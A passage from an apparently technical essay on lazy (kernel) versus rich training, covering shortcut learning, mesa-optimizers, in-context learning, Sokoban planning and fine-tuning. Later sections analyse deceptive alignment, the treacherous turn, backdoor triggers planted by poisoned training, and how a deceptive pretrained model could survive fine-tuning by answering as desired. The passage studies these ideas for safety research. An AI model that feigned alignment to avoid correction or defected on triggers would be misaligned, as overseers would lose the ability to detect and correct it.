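If every modular-addition problem in the training data comes with a colour that reveals the answer, the idealized lazy network from the previous section can generalize only by using the colour, because it can't work out the sum of an unseen pair. A rich network could learn to add. But if designers want a network to respond to the first number, and the training labels also match some function of the sum, only the rich network can learn the more complicated, unintended rule. The claim that unintended goals need feature learning holds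 for goals like this one, which depend on something the starting kernel can't express.

A network that can learn the intended feature may still come to rely on an easier cue. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer ReLU network whose intended task is XOR, deciding whether exactly one of two inputs is on. This is the odd-or-even problem that the lazy network in the previous section failed to learn. The data also contain a cue that predicts the label linearly. During training, this shortcut competes with the XOR feature and eventually suppresses it. The shortcut inevitably dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. The analysis doesn't compare lazy and rich training.

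### Shortcuts in both regimes

Classifiers have a similar problem. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of the land birds in front of land, so a network can get most of the training labels right from the background alone. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut, or a spurious correlation.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, explain shortcuts through the kernel's eigenvalues. They analyse a linear network trained on clustered data, where the clusters that have the shortcut contain far more examples. Suppose 95% of the examples lie in one cluster and 5% in another. The cluster centres are at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions, and the variance in every direction is 0.1. By their formulas, the eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the large cluster's direction seven times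 as fast as the small cluster's.

The imbalance persists after training. The output reaches 90% of its target at the centre of the large cluster but only 33% at the centre of the small one. If the variance within each cluster were 0.001, the figures would be 99.9% and 98%, so the spread within the clusters causes most of the imbalance. This result describes the best linear function for the data, so it applies whether or not the kernel stays fixed.

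Lim and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and similar datasets. Shortcut labels predicted the true labels less well than the intended features did, but they matched the kernel's leading eigenfunctions better. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) links how simple a spurious feature is to the largest eigenvalue of its covariance. It also proves a trade-off between avoiding the spurious feature and performing well on ordinary test data, so a model that relies on the shortcut can score better on such data than one that avoids it.

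The choice of loss can make this problem worse. Under squared loss, a lazy network reduces the errors along different eigenvectors independently. Under cross-entropy, each example's influence on the output depends on how confidently the network already classifies it. This influence is 1/(1 + eᵐ), where m is the output multiplied by the label (+1 or −1). It falls from 0.5 at m = 0 to 0.007 at m = 5. So once one cue has raised m to 5, the examples have about 75 times less influence, and a slower cue may never develop.

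*Gradient Starvation* (2020) derives this effect for networks in the lazy regime. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a simplified case where two features of unequal strength occur together in some of the examples. In one of its experiments, which use ordinary networks, a network had to classify coloured digits by whether they were above or below 5. Colour predicted the labels much better in training than in the test set, where it usually indicated the wrong answer. Accuracy was 91.1% in training and 23.7% on the test set.

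A penalty on large outputs, which keeps the examples from losing their influence, raised test accuracy to 68.4%. The network still learned the colour but also learned the shapes. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because the experimenters used the test environment to choose the settings. Lim and colleagues later showed for linear networks that a preference for the shortcut can persist under this kind of penalty, so starvation is only part of the explanation.

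Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) compare the regimes most directly, in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They define simplicity bias as reliance on a few directions in the input when other directions also contain enough information to classify it. To test for it, they keep an input's components along those few directions and replace the others with those of another input. If the network's output barely changes, the network makes little use of the replaced components.

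They prove that infinitely wide networks show this bias in both regimes, but the lazy result is weaker. Both theorems concern data in which one coordinate separates the classes linearly and others separate them only nonlinearly. In the rich regime, under some technical conditions, the network ends up using only the linear coordinate, so the swap does not change its output. The lazy theorem covers a much narrower dataset, in which the linear coordinate must be at least seven times as large as each of the others, and it guarantees only that the predicted label stays the same. Similarly, in the corridor, the losing cue kept some influence under lazy training but had none in the rich limit.

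For their experiments, they took the 2,048 features of an image network that had already trained on ImageNet and trained a small network with 100 hidden neurons on top. They used a rich or a lazy initialization and measured accuracy before and after the swap:

| Dataset | Directions kept (rich, lazy) | Rich: before and after | Lazy: before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1, 1 | 93.1%, 89.9% | 92.8%, 90.1% |
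| Imagenette, ten classes | 10, 15 | 79.5%, 75.9% | 80.0%, 68.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3, 6 | 91.9%, 91.5% | 90.5%, 89.7% |
| Digits joined to photographs | 1, 2 | 99.7%, 94.2% | 99.7%, 99.5% |

Both kinds of network relied on a tiny fraction of the available directions, even though a new network could classify well from the remaining directions. The swap also changed the lazy networks' raw outputs more than the rich networks' on three of the four datasets, all except the one with digits and photographs. I would not read much into the exact differences, because Morwani and colleagues used different methods to find the directions in each regime.

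In the rich networks, the first layer's weights gradually concentrated on a few directions, so the researchers could read the important directions off the weights. In the lazy networks, the weights stayed spread out, so the researchers had to search for directions that would reproduce the network's behaviour. A lazy network can therefore depend on a shortcut just as heavily as a rich one, with much less evidence of it in the weights.

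### Sensitivities left over from initialization

Lazy networks are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. This weakness doesn't come from any proxy in the data. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that such examples are easy to find for two-layer ReLU networks in the lazy regime, even when the networks do well on ordinary test data.

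We can see why in a linear model with random weights. Suppose the input is a vector of 10,000 numbers with length 1, and the weights are typically about 1 in size. The weighted sum is also about 1 in size, because most of the terms cancel. But the gradient with respect to the input is the weight vector, which has a length of about 100. Moving the input by 0.01 along the gradient, up or down as needed, therefore changes the output by about 1, and moving it by 0.02 will usually reverse the output's sign. With more input dimensions, the attacker needs an even smaller change.

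Lazy training can't remove this sensitivity to small input changes because it leaves the weights close to their random starting values. According to the theorem, a single small step in the input along the gradient flips the prediction on any given input with high probability. The theorem requires the network to be wide compared with the number of input dimensions, but not exponentially wide. For at least 90% of inputs, some such small change produces an error. The result holds for every training method that keeps the weights this close to initialization, including training on adversarial examples.

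Wang and colleagues report that robustness improved in their experiments as they let the weights move further, but moving further doesn't guarantee robustness. In *Gradient Starvation*, an ordinary convolutional network classified 92.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 30.1% after small adversarial changes. The penalty on large outputs raised accuracy on the altered images to 67.7%, so part of that network's weakness came from how it used the data.

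### Computing the bias before training

A lazily trained network can still learn an unintended goal, but its bias towards one cue or another is fixed at the start, so in principle researchers can calculate it before training. In the corridor, they can predict the output of −0.8 from the starting weights, the training examples and their labels alone. For a larger network trained with squared loss, they can use the closed-form solution from the first section. Cross-entropy has no such formula, but they can simulate the linearized network.

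Somebody still has to think of an input on which the cues conflict, or recognize a shortcut among the strongest eigenfunctions, as with the kernel-based explanations discussed earlier. For example, Lim and colleagues found that features with large eigenvalues on Waterbirds focused on the background.

The closed-form solution is also hard to apply to agents, because it requires a fixed set of training examples and an agent's actions determine its later examples. A lazy CoinRun agent would have a fixed kernel, but predicting its behaviour would require simulating the game along with the learning.

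In rich training, the bias also depends on how the features develop. Woodworth and colleagues can calculate the outcome exactly, but only for models much simpler than practical networks. For networks in general, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues look to singular learning theory, which studies how Bayesian inference chooses between solutions. With n examples, the theory gives each solution a cost of approximately

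n × loss + λ × log n

where λ measures the solution's complexity, and the solution with the lower cost is more probable. Suppose a simple, unintended solution has a loss 0.01 higher than the intended one, but its λ is lower by 40. With 1,000 examples, the extra loss costs 10 and the simplicity saves 276, so the unintended solution wins. With 100,000 examples, the figures are 1,000 and 461, and the intended one wins.

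If both solutions have the same loss, as "get the coin" and "move right" nearly do when the coin is always at the end, Bayesian inference selects the simpler one, however many examples of the same kind there are. This agrees with the finding that 100,000 varied levels did not stop agents from ignoring the coin, while a few levels with the coin elsewhere made a large difference. But gradient descent may not find the same solution as Bayesian inference. The calculation also requires knowing the complexity of both solutions, so researchers have to find the unintended one first.

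## Whether learned optimizers need feature learning

The agents in CoinRun competently ran to the end of the level, but the experiments don't show how they chose their moves. They might have compared several routes and taken the best, or learned to press right whenever nothing was in the way. In 2019, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues named the first kind of system a mesa-optimizer, meaning a trained model that itself searches for outputs that score well on an objective it represents internally. Training is also an optimizer, since it searches for weights with a low loss, but the model's internal objective is not guaranteed to match that loss.

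A mesa-optimizer that understands the training process could perform well only to avoid correction, then pursue its own objective later. *Deceptive Alignment*, part of the series by Hubinger and colleagues that set out these ideas, calls the extreme case a "treacherous turn", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It also cites a scenario in which such models defect while controlling large-scale infrastructure.

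### Search and control

Abram Demski argues in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't require explicit search. He points out that methods range along a continuum from trying every option to looking up a memorized answer. Binary search tries only a few options, and calculus can find the best one directly. A system that steers the world towards a bad outcome is just as harmful if it does so equally effectively without search. He therefore proposes a broader category, the mesa-controller, which covers any strategy that effectively steers towards an objective, including a thermostat's.

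Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected that this includes every competent policy, so "competent policy" would be an adequate name. Demski replied that he would exclude completely myopic systems, such as one that answers each question well without steering anything beyond the answer, though he had no settled definition of myopia.

Mesa-controllers don't need feature learning. The agent in the corridor steered towards the exit with a fixed kernel, and many kernels can learn a thermostat's rule, which is a linear function of the temperature.

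Demski also considers a narrower notion, in which the model explicitly represents its objective. He suggests that without this representation, there is little reason for a model that has learned one harmful behaviour to learn others that serve the same end. This fits lazy training, which carries a behaviour over to a new situation only as far as the kernel treats that situation as similar to the training examples. A common objective could connect situations that look nothing alike, so if any kind of learned optimizer needs feature learning, it is probably one with an explicit objective or explicit search.

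### Why lazy training should not produce search

The argument that learned optimizers need feature learning is that a mesa-optimizer runs an internal algorithm, and lazy training does not build one because it barely changes the network's inner workings. If a randomly initialized network does not already contain a mesa-optimizer, then training it lazily cannot produce one.

Linearization gives a more exact reason to believe this, because each weight change in a linearized network affects the output as though all the other weights still had their starting values. Search needs parts that use each other's results. If training changes one layer so that it computes a plan and another so that it uses the plan, the benefit comes from the two changes together, and the linearization leaves out that joint effect.

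The two-weight model from the first section shows how much this omits. Its output is A(uv − 1)x, with both weights starting at 1. If Δu and Δv are the changes in the weights, the learned slope is

A(Δu + Δv + ΔuΔv)

The joint term AΔuΔv contributes 0.25% of the final slope when A = 100 and 54% when A = 0.1. So a lazily trained network can adjust many parts separately, but it gains almost nothing from adapting them to one another.

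The argument leaves two possibilities open. The random network or its architecture might already supply the useful interactions, or a sum of fixed features might give the same answers as a search without performing one.

### An optimization step inside attention

Both possibilities appear in simple models of in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a pattern from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Demski calls it mesa-learning when a learning algorithm appears spontaneously inside a trained model, and notes that this may or may not involve search.

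Suppose each prompt contains n pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) with yᵢ = βxᵢ, followed by a query x_q. The slope β changes from prompt to prompt, and the network has to output βx_q. A linear attention head, which omits the softmax used in ordinary attention, can be as simple as three weights: a key k, a query weight q and a value v. It compares the query with each example, multiplies the result by that example's y, and averages:

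ŷ = vkq × s × x_q, where s = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ

This is the same as taking one step of gradient descent on the prompt. The slope estimate b starts at 0, and the step reduces the error (1/2n) Σᵢ(yᵢ − bxᵢ)². The gradient at b = 0 is −s, so a step with learning rate vkq gives b = vkq × s. Multiplying this b by x_q gives the head's output.

For example, if the pairs are (1, 3) and (−1, −3), then s is 3, and a head with vkq = 1 outputs −3 for the query −1. If the pairs are (1, −2) and (−1, 2), then s is −2 and the same weights output 2 for that query, so the head has learned a different slope from each prompt.

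In practice, training on tasks of this kind produces similar solutions. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) finds that trained softmax attention heads approximate a gradient-descent predictor. It also cites a proof that one gradient step is the best in-context learner a single layer of linear attention can implement. According to *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024), the ability to learn in context emerges when the loss drops suddenly as each head specializes.

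The three-weight head shows how rich training can produce a sudden drop in loss. If all inputs are ±1, s equals β and the head solves the task when vkq = 1. Suppose the weights all start at 0.1, β² averages 1 and the loss is half the squared error. Under gradient flow, each weight w grows at the rate w²(1 − w³). The weights take about 8.1 units of time to reach 0.5, and the loss falls by only 23% in that time. They reach 0.9 after another 1.4 units, when the loss is 7% of its starting value. Over the whole of training, the kernel grows 10,000-fold.

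Lazy training can reach the same solution. Suppose the head's output is 100(vkq − 1) × s × x_q and all three weights start at 1. Training has to bring vkq to 1.01, so each weight moves by 0.3% and the kernel grows by 1.3%. The trained network performs the same gradient step on the prompt. The architecture already multiplied the examples and the query together before training, so training only had to set the size of the step.

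This also works for inputs with D dimensions. For infinitely many linear heads with random starting weights, the kernel between two prompts is proportional to (s · s′)(x_q · x_q′), where s and x_q are now vectors. Lazy training can therefore learn any function of the form s · Mx_q, where M is a D × D matrix. The gradient step is the case where M is a multiple of the identity. If the prompts are long enough for s to equal the true slopes, D² suitable prompts determine M, so ten dimensions require 100 prompts.

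One gradient step is a very small piece of optimization, and few people would call it a search. For several steps, the difference between matching the answers and running the algorithm becomes clearer. With one-dimensional inputs whose average square is m, two steps at a learning rate of 1 give

b₁ = s, then b₂ = b₁ + (s − mb₁) = 2s − ms

A layered network could compute b₁ first and use it to compute b₂. A lazy network with the fixed features s × x_q and ms × x_q could make the same predictions by giving them coefficients of 2 and −1, without computing b₂ from an earlier estimate. Changing b₁ in the layered network would change everything after it, whereas the lazy network has no such intermediate result to change.

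Long computations are harder to imitate this way. Ten steps give s(10 − 45m + 120m² − … − m⁹), whose squared coefficients sum to about 185,000, compared with 5 for two steps. If the features have equal strength in the kernel, the squared weight change also grows by a factor of about 37,000, although smaller coefficients may approximate the result well over a limited range of m. So lazy training can produce the behaviour of a short optimization, and sometimes the optimization step itself, but building long chains of dependent steps seems to require rich training or an architecture that already contains the loop.

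The optimizer used for training also affects how such heads form. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) starts from equations by Zhang and colleagues for the key, query and value of each linear attention head. It finds that all the heads learn at the same time under an idealized version of Muon, a recent alternative to Adam. A model can therefore learn in-context optimization without a sequence of separate jumps in the loss.

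### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. A careless push can make a level impossible to finish, so looking ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent on 8-by-8 levels with four boxes. "Model-free" means that the designers gave the agent no explicit model of how its actions change the world. The agent was a recurrent network with three layers, each of which ran three times before every move.

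Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. They first looked for these plans by training probes to predict, from the activations at each grid square's position, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 parameters, and the probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board.

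The decoded directions formed routes between boxes and targets, growing forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at once. In some levels, the agent started to form a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans became more accurate.

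To check that the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they did the same with vectors from random probes.

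| Layer changed | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random baseline was surprisingly high and varied widely between probes, with standard deviations of over 30 percentage points for the agent's route. Even so, the trained probes did much better in every layer. This is strong evidence that the agent acts on its internal plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker because it consists mainly of examples. The probes decode the plans but not the objective the plans serve, so the agent meets the search part of the definition of a mesa-optimizer more clearly than the part about a represented objective.

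Bush and colleagues examined the agent after every million moves for the first 50 million, though they did not measure whether training was lazy or rich. The better the probes could decode the agent's plans, the more extra levels it solved when given time to think. This suggests that the planning developed during training. The probe scores alone would not prove it, because the probes predict the agent's own future moves, and a skilled agent may move more predictably than a beginner.

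The interventions provide more evidence about the training regime. One part of the agent's computation writes the plan and another acts on it. If training shaped both parts, the agent depends on the combined effect of those changes, which lazy training leaves out. But the architecture supplies the repeated rounds of computation, so some of the structure existed before training. Training a linearized copy of the agent would test this directly. If the copy could not solve levels that require planning, that would support the argument that feature learning is necessary, in a case where researchers have already found the plans.

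### Abstract rules from random layers

Some behaviour that appears to need a learned algorithm can arise with completely fixed features. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks where the answer depends on how symbols relate to one another, not on which symbols they are. In the simplest case, a network must output +1 for two equal symbols and −1 for two different ones. After training on pairs such as AA, BB and AB, it has to classify CC and CD, whose symbols it has never seen.

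They analysed an infinitely wide one-layer transformer in which only the final layer trains, so the hidden activations don't change. They proved that with enough varied data it learns any task in a large family of this kind, including simple questions about which value a program will print.

The proof looks at the kernel between strings that share no symbols. Suppose its value is 1 for two "same" pairs such as AA and BB, 0.8 for two "different" pairs, and 0.5 for one of each. If the training set contains many different symbols, these values describe almost all of its pairs. Let a be the total coefficient of the "same" examples and b that of the "different" ones. Fitting the labels requires

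a + 0.5b = 1 and 0.5a + 0.8b = −1

so a = 2.36 and b = −2.73. The new pair CC has the same similarities to the training data as AA did, so its output is also 1. CD gets −1 for the same reason.

As in modular addition, a fully connected network's kernel depends only on how many positions match between two inputs. CC and CD match no training pair in any position, so the network gives them the same output. The transformer can tell them apart because attention compares the symbols within a string. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also prove that fully connected networks trained in the usual ways fail on unseen symbols, however much training data they have. The proof applies beyond lazy training, so here the architecture matters more than the regime.

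The guarantee requires a lot of varied data. One part of the error bound shrinks as 1/√n for n examples, and a second part shrinks as 1/√ρ, where ρ measures the diversity of the symbols. If each example uses two of 1,000 equally common symbols, ρ is 500, and cutting the second part tenfold would take 100,000 symbols. The theorem also uses a cosine in place of the usual nonlinearity, although the researchers expect most other nonlinearities to work. Zhong and Andreas trained only the last layer of much narrower transformers and got poor results on most of their tasks.

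The result shows that generalizing by an abstract rule is not evidence that training built an algorithm. But recognizing equal symbols is much easier than searching, and a lazy network can use only the comparisons that its architecture provides. For example, the transformer's kernel treats all symbols alike, so it would not make 20 + 30 similar to 10 + 40 in modular addition.

### Deceptive agents in the tangent space

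The necessity argument assumes that a random network contains no mesa-optimizer. But in 2021, alignment researchers discussed the possibility that training could find harmful agents already present in the random network.

The discussion began with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which originally said that a large random network contains small subnetworks that could be trained alone to about the same accuracy as the whole network. Some people took it to mean that training picks out a subnetwork that already does the task. Wentworth thought this implausible for anything as complex as recognizing dogs, because networks are far too small to contain most possible circuits by chance.

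He proposed that the lottery tickets are instead the functions in the tangent space at the starting weights. On this view, training selects a function that fits the data rather than building one gradually. His main evidence was that the weights of very large networks move little during training. This account is accurate for lazy training, but not for real image classifiers, which go through a rich phase early in training.

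Demski argued that some versions of the hypothesis imply that deceptive circuits are present before training begins:

1. Call the actual training procedure T.
2. A clever adversary could design another procedure, T′, which produces a network that does nearly the same as intended on T's data but behaves malignly on certain other inputs. Attackers can do this in practice by poisoning the training data.
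3. If training only selects tickets, the ticket that T′ selects was already in the network when T began.
4. That ticket performs well on T's data, so T has no reason to reject it. There may be a good chance that T produces a network which behaves as though T′ had trained it.

Demski first thought of this as an argument against the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the conclusion seemed silly, but then became less sure. The conclusion would undermine a popular kind of safety proposal, which starts with a network that isn't deceptive and tries to train it so that it never becomes deceptive. If the deceptive ticket is there at the start, the assumption that the initial network isn't deceptive is false.

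A commenter objected that benign tickets might outnumber the deceptive one, so that the network as a whole behaves well. Demski answered that this could rescue a particular proposal if the mathematics worked out, but that each proposal would need to show it. The commenter also suggested that T′ creates the malign behaviour rather than finding it, just as someone could in principle be brainwashed to become violent on hearing a codeword they would otherwise have ignored. Demski agreed that this would remove the concern under the original lottery ticket hypothesis, but thought it fitted the tangent-space version less well.

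One participant expected deceptive agents that score well to outnumber aligned ones. Another replied that in this loose sense of "contain", even a rock contains many deceptive agents, because its physical states could be described as a computation that produces them.

### What the kernel formula says about the argument

A large network's tangent space contains a very wide range of functions. Suppose the kernel matrix is invertible for 1,000 training inputs and ten trigger inputs together, so that some function in the tangent space fits any labels on them. There are 1,024 ways to assign a positive or negative output to the triggers, and for each one, the tangent space contains a function that also fits the training data perfectly. These functions include the malign one and one that gives the opposite output on every trigger, so the malign function's presence in the tangent space shows very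 little about what training will produce.

Counting the functions doesn't settle the matter either, because their number doesn't determine which one gradient descent selects. If two functions in the tangent space agree on all of T's data, the difference between their weights is orthogonal to the gradient at every training input. Each step of lazy training is a combination of those gradients, so no step moves the weights in that direction. Training on T therefore neither strengthens nor removes any malign component already present in that direction.

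For example, let T contain one input, x₁, with a target of 1. The adversary's T′ adds a trigger, x₂, with a target of −1. Each input has a kernel value of 1 with itself and 0.2 with the other, and all outputs start at zero.

| | Coefficient of x₁ | Coefficient of x₂ | Output on x₁ | Output on x₂ | Squared weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on T | 1 | none | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Training on T′ | 1.25 | −1.25 | 1 | −1 | 2.5 |

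T could in principle have reached the T′ solution, since that solution fits x₁ perfectly. But the malign output comes from the −1.25 in the third column, and only an example of the trigger can produce that term. The malign function is therefore available under both procedures, but only T′ moves the weights towards it. This means the comparison with brainwashing was right for lazy training, although Demski thought it was hard to reconcile with the tangent-space picture.

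Training on T can still do harm through similarity between inputs. If the kernel value between x₁ and x₂ were −0.2, training on T would give the trigger an output of −0.2. The shortcuts described in the last section arise this way, and because they depend on T's own data, we can predict them without assuming a hidden agent.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues found the same limitation in a harmless setting. They proved that, early in training, the loss of a transformer that has to copy a single symbol hardly falls on an unseen symbol if the embeddings are very high-dimensional. The weight updates come from the training symbols' embeddings and are almost orthogonal to the update that the unseen symbol needs. With random embeddings of length 1 in 1,024 dimensions, the overlap between the updates for two symbols is typically about 0.001. Lazy training is equally bad at creating an unrequested bad behaviour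 in an unrelated direction.

The starting function also matters, because lazy training leaves its outputs unchanged on triggers unrelated to the training data. But at random weights those outputs are noise. If the ten outputs have independent random signs, they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching a particular malign pattern. Even a match would fall far short of deceptive alignment, which, in Demski's summary of Hubinger's usage, requires a misaligned inner optimizer that has an objective extending beyond the current training step, understands the training process, and cooperates with it to protect its own values.

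Hubinger's later talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) explains that a deceptive model tries to look aligned, so its behaviour in training can't distinguish it from an aligned one. Whether training produces a deceptive model therefore depends on which solutions training favours. He distinguishes high path dependence, where the final model depends on the route training took, from low path dependence, where similar runs end with much the same solution. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence, partly because of experiments in which gradient descent reached particular models about as often as drawing random weights until they fitted the data did.

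When lazy training under squared loss fully converges, the starting weights and the data determine the final function, whatever the order of the examples. This is an extreme case of low path dependence. But low path dependence doesn't imply that the solution was present at the start. Hubinger gives grokking as an example of low path dependence, and the modular-addition transformer that grokked built its circuit during training. Training runs could therefore all arrive at the same mesa-optimizer even if none of them began with one.

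The orthogonality argument isn't guaranteed to keep holding in rich training, because the gradients at the training inputs change along with the weights. A direction that at first had no effect on the network's outputs on the training data may affect them later. We therefore can't determine from the starting tangent space whether Demski's conclusion is correct for rich training.

### Starting from a pretrained model

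Demski's worry about the starting point is more serious when training begins from a pretrained model. Pretraining can build procedures that a random network lacks, and later training can use them without building new ones. Boix-Adserà and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to distinguish strings of the form αβα from those of the form αββ. The pretrained model reached a lower test loss than a randomly initialized copy. Some of the pretrained model's attention heads had weight matrices with strong diagonals, which make it easier to check whether two symbols are the same. The researchers suggest that these may explain the advantage.

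A model could likewise already have a search procedure or an unwanted objective when fine-tuning begins. The necessity argument would then not be reassuring, because even perfectly lazy fine-tuning would leave that procedure in place and could change what it is used for.

The two-input example shows how such a behaviour could survive. Suppose that after pretraining the model outputs −1 on the trigger and 0 on x₁. Lazy fine-tuning on x₁ with a target of 1 raises the trigger's output by 0.2, to −0.8. If the output on x₁ were already 1, the error would be zero and the trigger's output would stay at −1. A deceptive model that gives the desired answer on every fine-tuning example also has zero error, so it gets no gradient in either the lazy or the rich regime.

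## Whether fine-tuning a language model is lazy

A language model that is lazily fine-tuned after rich pretraining is very different from one that is lazily trained from scratch, because it already contains learned features. Lazy fine-tuning keeps the model close to its linearization around the pretrained weights, so these features hardly change and the model only combines them in new proportions. Evidence that fine-tuning is lazy is therefore not evidence that the model lacks circuits or goals.

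The two-weight model from the first section can show both lazy and rich training. With A = 0.1, learning y = x from scratch is rich, because the kernel grows 11-fold. If we then fine-tune the trained model on y = 1.1x, uv only has to rise from 11 to 12, and the kernel grows by 9%. If we fine-tune it on y = 5x, uv has to rise to 51, and the kernel grows 4.6-fold.

Chizat and colleagues' criterion κ, which guarantees lazy training when it is small, explains the difference. It was 5 at the start of pretraining and 0.045 at the start of fine-tuning on y = 1.1x, partly because the target is closer and partly because pretraining has made the output more sensitive to the weights. Similarly, pretraining may have brought a language model close to the desired behaviour, and the right inputs may already be similar under its kernel.

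If fine-tuning is lazy, the formula from the section on kernels, a sum over training examples, also applies to it, with the pretrained model as the initial function and the empirical NTK at the pretrained weights as the kernel. Fine-tuning would then build few new features, and researchers could predict its effects from the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data.

### Kernel regression compared with fine-tuning

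In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested this on RoBERTa-base, a small language model that fills in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class, and repeated each experiment on five random samples of the data.

The model was fine-tuned in two ways. The standard way puts a new classifier on top of the model's activations. The other way adds a prompt to the input. To classify a film review, for example, one could add "It was ___" and compare the model's probabilities for "great" and "terrible". The prompt turns the task into the kind of problem the model was pretrained on.

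The table shows average test accuracy with prompts and 64 examples per class. Fine-tuning uses plain gradient descent on small batches, and the kernel column is for kernel regression with the pretrained model's empirical NTK.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3% | 65.5% |
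| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, where solving a task meant reaching at least 90% of the accuracy of fine-tuning. With a prompt, the kernel came within 3 percentage points of fine-tuning on some tasks, but without one it fell up to 16 points behind on those same tasks.

Malladi and colleagues explain this with a theorem about very wide pretrained networks. If the error signal on the new task before fine-tuning shrinks to zero as the network gets wider, then fine-tuning with a prompt is lazy under some technical conditions. A newly added classifier can't meet this requirement because it starts out making errors at any width. The explanation fits the failure on TREC, where the prompt was just a colon, but it fits the sentence-pair tasks less well. On two of them the kernel worked even though the pretrained model did little better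 than guessing, and on SNLI the kernel did poorly even though the pretrained model did much better than guessing.

Good performance by the kernel shows only that lazy training could solve the task. To find out whether the actual fine-tuning was lazy, Malladi and colleagues also inserted the weight change from fine-tuning into the linearized model, measured how much of the improvement remained, and compared the kernels before and after fine-tuning. Eight tasks consistently passed all the tests. On AG News the kernel performed well, but fine-tuning with Adam was not lazy. They suggest that a very small learning rate could have solved this task lazily, but that the search for the best settings selected a larger one.

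The thresholds were lenient. The linearized model had to recover only half of the improvement, and the average relative change in the kernel had to be below 2. The two-weight model passes both tests at A = 1, even though its kernel doubles. With its final weights, the linearized model gives a slope of 0.83, so it recovers 83% of the improvement. Malladi and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand for ease of presentation and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers. Their experiments cover only one small model and very little data. The studies of larger models described below mostly examine changes in the weights and don't repeat these kernel tests.

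### Linearized fine-tuning and task arithmetic

Results on image models gave less support to the lazy account. In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) fine-tuned three sizes of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. The eight tasks included recognizing traffic signs and classifying satellite images. When they inserted the resulting weight changes into the linearized model, accuracy fell significantly at every size, so ordinary fine-tuning had left the lazy regime.

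Training the linearized model directly worked almost as well as ordinary fine-tuning on most tasks. So CLIP could have learned these tasks lazily with little loss in performance, as RoBERTa could have learned AG News, but ordinary training was not lazy.

Their paper is mainly about task arithmetic, which edits a model by adding and subtracting task vectors. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights. Adding the vectors of several tasks to the pretrained weights can produce a model that does all of those tasks, and subtracting a task's vector can make the model forget that task.

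The effects of two task vectors add up in a linearized model, but in an ordinary network they also interact. In the two-weight model with A = 1, learning y = x changes each weight by 0.414. Adding that change twice gives a slope of 2.34 instead of 2. The table shows how much this matters for CLIP. "Eight tasks added" is the average accuracy across the tasks, so higher is better. "One task removed" is the accuracy left on the task that the model was supposed to forget, so lower is better, provided the model keeps 95% of its accuracy on ImageNet.

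| | Eight tasks added: smallest, largest model | One task removed: smallest, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 48.4%, 64.4% | 48.4%, 64.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4%, 85.1% | 24.0%, 18.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, linearized afterwards | 57.1%, 75.2% | 14.8%, 12.1% |
| Linearized fine-tuning | 76.5%, 88.5% | 10.9%, 7.9% |

Linearized fine-tuning gave the best results in both tests. Linearizing after fine-tuning kept 38% of the gain from adding tasks in the smallest model and 52% in the largest. The largest model would narrowly pass the 50% test that Malladi and colleagues used, although they applied it to single tasks. Whether fine-tuning counts as lazy can therefore depend on the threshold as much as on the model.

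Even in a linearized model, training on images of cars changes the outputs on satellite images if the kernel values between the two are large. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that the kernel eigenfunctions CLIP uses for satellite images concentrate on those images, with much less weight on cars. This separation comes from pretraining. When they fine-tuned the smallest model from random weights, it reached 48.5% accuracy on single tasks, but adding the eight vectors gave 5.5%, which is about chance. Linearized fine-tuning from random weights failed in the same way.

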